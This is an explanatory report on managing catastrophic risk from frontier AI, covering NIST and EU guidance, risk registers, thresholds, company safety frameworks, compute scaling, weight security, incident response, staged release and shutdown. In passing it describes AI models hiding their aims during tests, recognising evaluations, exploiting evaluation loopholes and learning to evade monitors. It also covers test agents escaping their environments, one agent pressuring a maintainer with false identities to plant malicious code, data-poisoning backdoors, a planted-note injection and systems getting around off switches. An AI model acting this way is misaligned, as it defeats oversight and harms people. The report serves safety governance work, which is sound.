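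Barrett and colleagues recommend using public databases of AI incidents to estimate likelihood. These databases are helpful for invented court cases, which happen often, but provide little evidence about a disaster that has never happened. If the example company ranked its list by likelihood alone, the court case would come near the top and the pathogen near the bottom. The Profile advises also weighing magnitude, which reverses that order.

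### Risks that nobody can measure yet

Under Measure 1.1, the AI RMF subcategory on choosing measurements, an organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Barrett and colleagues add that a developer must not ignore a risk because it is difficult to measure, especially if the impact could be severe or catastrophic. For risks that cannot be quantified well, they suggest qualitative methods such as human rights impact assessments, red teaming and rewards for outsiders who report faults.

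Measure 3.2 covers tracking such risks. Barrett and colleagues recommend a risk register, a list that the company updates as it learns more. They give the example of a model that appears to have learned good behaviour in training but hasn't. When they wrote, no technique for examining a model's internal workings could reliably detect this, so they wanted developers to record the risk in the register.

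Campos and colleagues suggest what each entry should contain. It includes a risk indicator, which is a measurement that stands in for the risk, and a control indicator, which does the same for the effectiveness of the safeguards. An entry for the example model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | The model behaves well in tests and pursues a different aim in real use |
| Owner | Head of alignment research |
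| Level before and after safeguards | Impact potentially very high, likelihood unknown in both cases |
| Risk indicator | Share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested |
| Control indicator | Share of deliberately planted bad behaviour that the monitoring system catches |
| Action plan | Compare behaviour in tests and in internal use every month |

The company should also decide in advance what would make it reassess an entry. Under Measure 3.1, the Profile lists possible triggers, including a safeguard that doesn't work as expected, a near miss, and much more powerful AI arriving earlier than planned.

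A risk register keeps risks from being forgotten, but a company can also leave uncomfortable risks in it indefinitely. The entry above could stay unchanged through three releases if no company rule connected it to the decision to release. The company's risk limits have to make that connection.

### Analysis under the EU Code

Signatories of the EU Code must analyse every systemic risk they have identified. Commitment 3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides this work into five activities, which may overlap. For a gang that locks a hospital's files, the example company would:

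1. gather information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as reports of past ransom attacks;
2. evaluate the model, for instance by having it look for software flaws and write code to exploit them;
3. model the risk, building on the scenarios it has already written;
4. estimate the probability and severity of that harm;
5. monitor the model after release for signs that criminals are using it.

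The evaluations, risk modelling and estimates must be at least "state-of-the-art", and the evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include sets of questions, human uplift studies and "model organisms". Human uplift studies compare people working with and without the model. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a fault so that they can study it.

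The Code requires signatories to make some estimate of every systemic risk, including loss of control, whereas the Berkeley Profile lets users track a risk without estimating its probability. Under the Code, the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore both comply and still produce estimates that nobody can compare. A range is best for most purposes because it shows how uncertain the company is.

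### What a capability test shows about harm

Most of the evidence for these estimates comes from capability tests. If the example model breaks into a test network, the company knows that the model can do so under test conditions. It doesn't yet know whether a gang would choose this model, could carry out the other steps of an attack, or would get past a real hospital's defences.

A poor test result is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a good one, because the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability. If a model completes a task in 5 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it considered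 the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026). Campos and colleagues want testers to make at least as much effort as a real attacker would, so that the results give an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

Situational awareness is another problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations.

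Even a clear test result can leave the level of biological risk uncertain. In explaining its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its models pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly and easily. It can no longer argue from these tests that the risk is low, but passing them isn't good evidence that the risk is high either, since making a weapon takes more than answering questions. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

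According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help beginners trying to develop biological weapons. Treating an unclear result as evidence of danger is reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic, but a company that does so may have to apply its strictest safeguards to every new model from now on.

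Expert judgement can help relate test scores to real harm. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks then form a test whose score is meant to indicate whether a model raises the risk by that much. The test is only as reliable as the experts' judgement, but other people can examine that judgement.

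### Setting a limit

For Map 1.5, the AI RMF subcategory on risk tolerance, Barrett and colleagues want developers to set thresholds that prevent any inadequately mitigated risk with a "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes. A threshold can be a number, a description or both. It should reflect widely shared views about unacceptable risks to users and society as well as the developer's own tolerance.

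The general rule doesn't define "substantial", so one company could take it to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000. The example is more useful than the rule. A company could refuse to develop or deploy AI agents capable of causing physical or psychological harm if there is a substantial chance that the agents won't follow human intentions and nobody can currently prevent or detect this adequately. Being unable to detect a problem would then count against going ahead, so the register entry about a model's hidden aims would affect the decision even though the likelihood of such aims is unknown.

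Barrett and colleagues also suggest a margin of safety for models that may have unknown properties, especially frontier models. The margin is the gap between the worst plausible failure and the threshold for unacceptable risk, just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than its heaviest expected load.

The EU Code makes a safety margin compulsory for signatories. Under Commitment 4, the margin must allow for three possibilities: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. Neither document specifies the size of the margin. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a stated margin can be hard to apply. An early version of its policy included a sixfold buffer for further scaling, but the company later said that its techniques couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough to establish such a buffer.

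Commitment 4 also requires "systemic risk tiers", which are levels that the company defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must always be at least one that the model hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, the example company might define them as follows:

- Tier 1: the model solves exercises from university security courses.
- Tier 2: it breaks into a small firm's network without human help.
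- Tier 3: it breaks into a well-defended hospital or electricity company without human help.

The company's framework must describe which safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The company can use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that the Code always includes. It must also judge the overall systemic risk, because risks that are acceptable separately can add up. If five independent dangers each have a 1 percent chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 5 percent.

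The tiers make a signatory commit before it sees the test results. But each signatory defines and justifies its own tiers, so it could set Tier 3 so high that no model would reach it for years.

### Linking capabilities to safeguards

Campos and colleagues at SaferAI start instead from how much risk is tolerable. They argue that regulators should ideally set this level through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own figure until regulators do. The company then divides the total among different dangers. If it expects large benefits from better programming skills, for example, it might allot more of its risk budget to cyberattacks and less to another danger.

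It then sets thresholds in pairs, so that when a risk indicator reaches a certain value, a control indicator must reach a corresponding one. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must have a specified level of protection against theft. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent per year.

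The tolerated risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. A company that wants a more capable model at the same level of risk needs better safeguards. Without them, it has to pause development. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a developer may be able to vary only its model's capability.

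This is a clearer rule than "add appropriate safeguards" because the company has to say how good the safeguards must be before it chooses them. But the numbers are hard to find. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to risks quantitatively is still challenging with current methods.

### A decision that depends on one number

Suppose the example company wants to set a limit for the hospital scenario. It defines an event as a ransom attack that costs hospitals at least $100 million, and decides that its model may add at most 0.05 such events per year, or one every twenty years. The figures are invented.

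1. Without the model, criminal gangs make ten serious attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success. That gives 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 events per year.
2. With the model but no safeguards, they make twelve attempts, each with a 3 percent chance. That gives 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 events per year.
3. The model therefore adds 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 events per year, which is more than three times the limit.
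4. If safeguards stop 75 percent of the added events, 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 remain. This is below the limit, and the company can release the model.
5. If they stop only 50 percent, 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 remain, and it can't.

The safeguards have to stop at least 69 percent (1 − 0.05/0.16). In Campos and colleagues' terms, this is the control threshold given the model's capability and the company's limit.

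The company must now test whether its safeguards are that good. It hires testers to make 40 realistic attempts to get the model's help with an attack, and the safeguards stop 30 of them, or 75 percent. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent. If the safeguards stop only 60 percent of attempts, 0.064 events remain, which is over the limit, so the test result is consistent with either proceeding or not.

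If the safeguards stop 300 of 400 attempts, the interval narrows to about 70 to 79 percent, which is just good enough. But more attempts of the same kind can't show whether the testers resemble real criminals. A gang might work on the problem for months, and once it found a way around the safeguards, it could sell the method to others.

If the company kept half of its limit in reserve as a margin of safety, the remaining risk could be at most 0.025, and the safeguards would have to stop 84 percent. The 75 percent result would then fail, however many tests were run. The company would have to improve the safeguards or offer the model only to customers it had checked.

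The other inputs are uncertain too. If each attempt with the model succeeded 3.4 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, safeguards that stop 75 percent of attempts would leave 0.052 events, again over the limit. No expert can reliably tell 3 percent from 3.4 percent. But the calculation is worth doing because the company can use it to identify which measurements could change its decision.

Limiting the risk each model adds doesn't limit the total risk. If five developers each added 0.04 events per year, and their effects didn't overlap, they would double the original rate of 0.2 even though each stayed within its limit. If each company compares its model with whatever criminals can already use, then once one dangerous model is available, a second of equal ability appears to add almost nothing. The example company should therefore also record the risk compared with a world without such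 models.

### Numbers or descriptions

Campos and colleagues prefer numerical limits in the long term and take aviation as their model. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation can use such a figure because engineers can test parts separately and have decades of records from aircraft in service. AI developers have no comparable record for the events that worry them most.

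For the near future, they accept a description of the harm combined with a numerical probability. As an illustration, they give a limit of 10 percent per year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit would be very lax, since it would allow a 65 percent chance of damage within ten years. Readers can work this out because the limit is a number. If a company promised only to avoid "substantial" risk, it could have the same limit in mind and readers would not know.

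In the hospital example, a small change to an uncertain estimate could change the decision. Suppose the safeguards stop only 50 percent of the added attacks, and a manager who wants to release the model persuades the team to lower the estimated success rate of each attempt from 3 percent to 2.5 percent. The model would then add 0.1 events, of which 0.05 would remain after safeguards, and the company could go ahead. Nobody could prove the manager wrong, whereas a test result, such as whether the model broke into a well-defended test network without help, would be harder to dispute.

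A company should probably use a description to decide when it must act and a numerical range to decide how effective its safeguards must be. If the harm would be irreversible, it should base the decision on the pessimistic end of the range. This will sometimes hold back a safe model, which is a real drawback, but the company can release it later if better evidence arrives.

### The decision to proceed

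Manage 1.1 covers the decision whether to proceed, which Barrett and colleagues want developers to make at every major stage or investment. The example company would therefore decide before the main training run, before internal use and before release. Each time, it would check its unacceptable-risk thresholds, the possibility of catastrophic impacts, and whether it had given the model an objective that could encourage bad behaviour. It would also consider unintended uses, since a model that is good at helping with programming may also be good at helping with hacking.

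The Profile doesn't prescribe whether to proceed, though it cites NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. The EU Code allows signatories to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, a signatory may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains its decision and states the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In the hospital example, one such condition would be evidence that the safeguards stop less than 69 percent of the added attacks. Writing down these conditions before release makes it harder for the company to dismiss such evidence afterwards.

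### The thresholds of three companies

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on descriptions of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. One of its thresholds concerns AI that would double the overall rate of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. After readers found the original wording ambiguous, Anthropic clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet this threshold. In May, it revised another threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, the company had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

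OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI published a further document on legal compliance in May 2026, but says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

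Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also covers models that might undermine human control.

| Company | What the thresholds describe | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons; a doubling of the rate of AI progress | Safeguards the company plans to adopt alone, plus stronger ones it recommends to the whole industry |
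| OpenAI | High and Critical capability in three areas | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Protection of the weights and a review of safeguards before release |

The frameworks differ more in which risks they cover than in their method. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through its usage rules and investigations of misuse, whereas Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's announcement also listed nuclear and radiological risks among subjects that still needed research. Manipulation, nuclear and radiological risks are all on the EU Code's compulsory list, so a company that signed the Code can't rely on OpenAI's three areas alone.

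None of these thresholds sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Anthropic now publishes reports that quantify the risks of its deployed models, which should make its judgements easier to examine, but these estimates don't limit how much risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide. The critique also objects that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

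That response became urgent sixteen months later, in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. The company had concluded this the previous night, after a few days of testing and expert assessment. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the finding, together with a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name, so the finding did not permanently prevent release.

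OpenAI's announcement is a good example of a threshold working as an alarm, because the company acted on a result it couldn't rule out and told the public quickly. But a company that is still strengthening its containment when the alarm goes off has little time left to finish, and planning before training should prevent that.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

A threshold matters most when complying with it would set the developer back. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise to comply even then. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

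Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the safeguards the company will pursue alone from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It also introduces nonbinding public safety goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself. Anthropic will publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to make a convincing case. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for the most capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest level of protection against theft of model weights was currently impossible and would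 probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Competition was also a reason. A company statement referred to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy now has an appendix of Anthropic's commitments related to competitors.

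The competition argument has some force. If a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the world gets the dangerous capability slightly later and from a company that may take less care. The careful developer also loses revenue for safety research and influence over regulation. But almost any company could use the argument to justify continuing, since each can point to the others. The argument also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing it had competitors.

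In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some conclude that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. Others now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. The critics also ask why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

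PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it explained this revision openly, but the critics are right about the main point. A promise to stop is useful because other people can rely on it when stopping becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one as stopping was becoming more difficult. The change also weakens the case for letting companies set their own limits, because a company can change a limit just before it would apply.

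Although Anthropic removed its promise to pause, it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, and it did pause in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company held back its newest model to develop protections against unauthorised hacking, and said it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

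The delay is evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would never let safety interfere with its business. But it is a much smaller step than the old commitment required, because it postpones only release, while the original promise also covered training. Anthropic also chose how long the delay would last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, chief executive Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing in November, but its policy no longer requires it to pause the next time its safeguards fall behind.

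## Choosing controls before and after release

In the hospital example, the company could release its model only if the safeguards stopped at least 69 percent of the added attacks. It can't rely on one safeguard, because each fails in some circumstances. If one control stops half of the attacks and a second stops half of the rest, together they stop 75 percent. But if whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, they stop only 50 percent. The company therefore needs controls that fail in different ways, and it has to put some in place before training starts.

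### Training data

Under Manage 1.3, the AI RMF subcategory on responding to high-priority risks, Barrett and colleagues suggest training on trusted data instead of unfiltered web data. This makes it harder for an outsider to plant text that gives the model a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The EU Code also lists checking for tampering and removing data that could teach the model undesirable habits, such as giving reasons that don't match how it reached its answer.

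A data audit examines what the training set contains. The example company's 30 trillion tokens might come from 30 billion documents. If an attacker had planted 1,000 of them, an auditor who read a random sample of 100,000 would have about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing one. Software has to do most of the searching, and it finds only the patterns it is programmed to detect. Audits are better at catching larger problems, such as an entire collection of papers on dangerous pathogens. Removing those papers reduces the model's knowledge, though a user who has copies can still paste them into a prompt.

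### Increasing compute in steps

Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers increase the compute for frontier models gradually and test the model after each increase. They give "not more than three times" as an example of a limit for each increase. Smaller increases give testers a better chance of noticing a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

Suppose the example company already sells a well-tested predecessor that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The planned model needs 1.8 × 10^26, or nine times as much. With a limit of three, the company first has to train and test an intermediate model:

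1. 3 × 2 × 10^25 = 6 × 10^25 operations for the intermediate model.
2. 3 × 6 × 10^25 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations for the planned model.

The intermediate model could have about 580 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. On the same 50,000 chips, it would take four weeks to train and cost about $67 million, compared with $200 million for the planned model. The company could recover some of the intermediate model's cost by selling access to it.

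The company can also use the intermediate model to check its earlier forecast. The trend from its smaller models predicts that the intermediate model will solve about 45 percent of a set of hacking tasks and that the larger planned model will solve 55 percent. If the intermediate model solves 60 percent, the company learns before it starts the larger run that the forecast was too low and that it has already passed the 50 percent line at which it needs much stronger protection of the weights.

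If a stricter limit allowed each step only to double the compute, the company would need three intermediate models. Together they would take at least 1.6 × 10^26 operations, nearly as many as the planned model itself. The company could use less compute by saving a copy of the planned model a third of the way through training and testing that instead. But the copy won't have had the later training that makes a model useful, so the tests may understate what a finished model of that size could do.

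The method fails when capability grows faster than compute. If the company's researchers have doubled what they get out of each operation, a threefold step is equivalent to a sixfold one. Reinforcement learning and new tools can have a similar effect. The company should therefore treat a threefold step as the upper limit, and use smaller steps whenever it has changed its training method. If it takes a larger step, Barrett and colleagues want particularly heavy testing of the new model.

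### Protecting the weights

Commitment 6 of the EU Code covers model theft and unauthorised access. A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code covers foreign intelligence services only under "other expected threat actors", but a company with one of the world's most capable models should expect them.

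The signatory then chooses measures to meet the goal. The Code's list includes:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- limits on who can enter the data centre;
- a review, at least every six months, of the people and software with access;
- background checks on staff;
- isolation of the model, so that it can't copy itself out.

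A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and strengthen protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

Another measure on the list limits how fast data can leave the machines. At two bytes per parameter, the example model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the company limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. The limit works well for an unreleased model with a few hundred users, but is harder to apply to servers that send text to millions of customers.

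None of these measures reliably stops an employee who needs access for work. The example company may also rent its chips, which leaves some of the protection to the cloud provider. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants cloud providers to protect weights and to agree with developers on a level of protection that matches the risk of misuse.

### Incidents during training and testing

An agent that escapes its test environment can do harm without stealing anything. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers consider preventing models from learning freely from the live web and from filling in web forms. After several such escapes in 2026, the US government published more detailed advice for the testing period.

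On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in training and evaluation. The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, largely because an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov, had required agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

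The practices introduce the term "control incident". National Law Review (2026) explains that this is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures that the operator set to define the task or keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

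Suppose the example company asks its model to break into a practice network, and the model attacks a stranger's server because the answer might be there. That is a control incident. If a firewall blocks the attempt, it is probably a near miss. If the model attacks the server because a criminal has hidden an instruction on a web page, the attack is neither, since an adversary directed it. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

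The agencies group the ten practices into five phases:

1. Prepare. Give agents only the access they need, send their network traffic through a monitored gateway, and rehearse stopping them. Expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up frequently.
2. Detect. Monitor the agents' reasoning and actions as well as the computers and network, and keep the logs where agents can't change them.
3. Respond. Stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel any passwords they obtained, and preserve the evidence, including the weights.
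4. Recover. Rebuild from a version known to be sound, and restart only after checking that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. Replaying the incident can show whether the new controls would have caught it.
5. Report. Tell outsiders whose systems the agents compromised, make any reports the law requires, and share the lessons with the government and the public.

Preparation includes a risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment starts. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that work should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. One assessment can cover several runs, so the example company might write one for all hacking tests of the intermediate model and another before the main run. But "satisfied" is no more precise than the thresholds in other voluntary documents, and the leaders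 who decide are often those who want the run to start. The agencies also recommend outside auditors, who could reduce this problem.

If the company penalises the model in training whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor instead of learning to behave. The agencies therefore advise using recovery methods that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

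Test results from Britain suggest that preparation deserves most of the effort. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July 2026, agents tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. The investigators found no resulting harm. This 8 percent rate doesn't apply to ordinary products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full abilities. Without internet access, the agents could not have taken these actions, but the test would have revealed less.

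TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* is an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. It objects that the practices are written for AI developers, although about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. It also criticises the practices for excluding actions that an adversary directed. The first objection is only partly fair, since the fifth phase covers notifying victims, but the document offers little help to a company that finds an unfamiliar agent in its systems. The second matters because staff often won't know at first who or what caused an agent's behaviour. The example company should use the same response plan whether or not an adversary directed the agent, and classify the incident later.

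NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response, possibly with separate parts for attacks on AI systems and for harm from misuse or malfunction. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

### Safeguards in the product

Commitment 5 of the EU Code requires safety mitigations that suit the way the company releases the model and withstand attempts to defeat them. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the most familiar mitigations are training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs.

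Refusals stop casual misuse, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute describes such safeguards as often brittle, because a model that declines a request may comply when the user rewords it. A separate filter can catch some of what refusals miss. It is weaker against a group that splits an attack into questions spread over several accounts, because no single conversation looks suspicious. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. According to the Code, for example, training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

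Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an AI system no more capability than it needs to work reliably, and access only to what someone has specifically allowed. Developers can't follow the first suggestion very far with a foundation model, because customers pay for its range of abilities, but they can with products built on it. An assistant that answers questions about parcel deliveries doesn't need to run code or send money, and if it can't do either, someone who tricks it can do much less damage.

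They also want developers to tell customers which uses are unacceptable. Honest customers then know what to avoid, and the company has grounds to close an account, though a written rule won't stop a criminal.

### Staged and structured access

Manage 2.4 covers switching off systems that behave in unintended ways. For this purpose, Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual release, structured access, or both. Structured access means that people use the model through an interface the developer controls. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and offered GPT-3 and GPT-4 through an interface, partly to reduce misuse. Meta gave full access to OPT-175B only to researchers, for non-commercial work.

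A small release can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. If the example company starts with a hundred vetted customers who together hold 200,000 conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations will occur about 20 times a day, and the company can fix it before most people have access. A fault that appears once in 10 million conversations will occur only about every 50 days at this stage, but ten times a day once customers hold 100 million conversations a day.

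Vetted customers are also unlikely to include criminals, so a first stage without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about misuse. The company could partly make up for this by paying testers to attack the model during each stage. It should decide in advance what would make it postpone the next stage, because by then sales staff will have promised access to people on the waiting list.

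### Open weights

Barrett and colleagues want developers of models at or near the frontier to begin with a closed or structured release, even if they plan to publish the weights eventually, because developers can't recall weights once they publish them. They say developers should publish the weights only after a long enough period of use and testing without substantial harm, and that models beyond the current frontier need the longest period.

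The rule doesn't specify how long is enough or define the frontier, though Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer planning an open release may compare its model with others whose weights are already public. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could still make a dangerous ability freely available.

Six months without incident on the example company's own servers don't show that the weights are safe to publish, because filters and account bans may have prevented harm. If the company wanted to publish, it should have experts remove the model's refusals, measure what the model can do, and base the decision mainly on that result. The period of hosted use would still help it find unexpected abilities.

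Barrett and colleagues cite Grok-1 as a model that went through a staged release before xAI published its weights. They say they don't know what safety testing xAI did, so the example shows only that a commercial developer can follow this sequence.

Open weights let researchers study a model directly and let a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company. The argument for waiting is that a six-month delay postpones some of these benefits by six months, whereas a developer can never undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

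### Dividing the work with companies that build on the model

The principle in Govern 2.1 assigns a task to any organisation that has much better information than others, or enough information or ability to do something useful. Barrett and colleagues extend this to organisations that only have reason to think they could acquire the ability. For example, a developer with no staff who can test for dangerous capabilities is still responsible for that testing if it has reason to think it could hire them.

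Suppose a software firm uses the example model to build an assistant for clinics. The work might divide like this:

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test whether the model could help make a pathogen | The developer | It has the version without safeguards |
| Explain the model's known limits | The developer | It has the test results |
| Decide which symptoms go straight to a nurse | The software firm | It knows how the clinics work |
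| Test a version fine-tuned on medical records | The software firm | It has the records and the changed model |
| Report that the model overlooks heart attacks in women | The software firm, to the developer | Other medical products may have the same fault |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. Fine-tuned models often have capabilities that the original lacks, so Barrett and colleagues suggest that firms that substantially extend a model should also consider the guidance for developers.

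The principle works best when one organisation clearly knows more. When both know a little, each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. The example company should therefore state in its contracts who is responsible for what, including how quickly each side must report incidents to the other. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms of this kind, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

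Barrett and colleagues suggest "three lines of defence" within the developer. The research team manages the risks of its own work and reports to the chief executive. A separate risk team and an internal audit team report to the board, so a head of research can't quietly overrule them.

### Monitoring and unknown risks

After release, the company watches for misuse and for faults that its tests missed. The EU Code's examples of monitoring include collecting user feedback, paying outsiders who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

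Rare misuse is hard to pick out of so much ordinary traffic. If one in a million of the 100 million daily conversations is part of a serious attack, there are 100 such conversations a day. A filter that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 99 attacks and about 100,000 innocent conversations. Checking each for two minutes would take over 400 people working eight hours a day. In practice the company would use a second automated check and send only the worst cases to people, but each additional check also misses some attacks.

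Monitoring is still immature. NIST (2026) reviewed the literature and held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Investigators also want to keep records of prompts and outputs, which conflicts with protecting the medical or business secrets those records may contain.

Manage 2.3 covers responding to a risk that nobody had identified. Suppose a researcher outside the company discovers, three months after release, that anyone who plants a note in a shared folder can direct the model's later sessions. The company first confirms the finding and switches off the folder feature, then warns customers who use it. It looks for signs that anyone has already exploited the weakness, corrects the cause, and tests the correction before restoring the feature. The company can do all this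 without having predicted the problem, but it needs an up-to-date list of customers, someone on duty with authority to disable a feature, and a way to disable it without shutting down the whole service.

Agents make containment harder. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can access several connected services, so the company also has to cancel the agent's credentials. Investigators may then be unable to reproduce the incident, because the same model can respond differently under similar conditions.

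### Shutdown and withdrawal

Barrett and colleagues recommend considering an emergency shutdown procedure, like the off switch on an industrial robot. For a large training run on rented computers, the company could keep the run in one or a few known data centres and have a direct line to the operator, who could cut the power on request. Barrett and colleagues note that very advanced systems might find ways around an off switch. A physical switch that people control from outside the model's network is harder for the model to interfere with, but it would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

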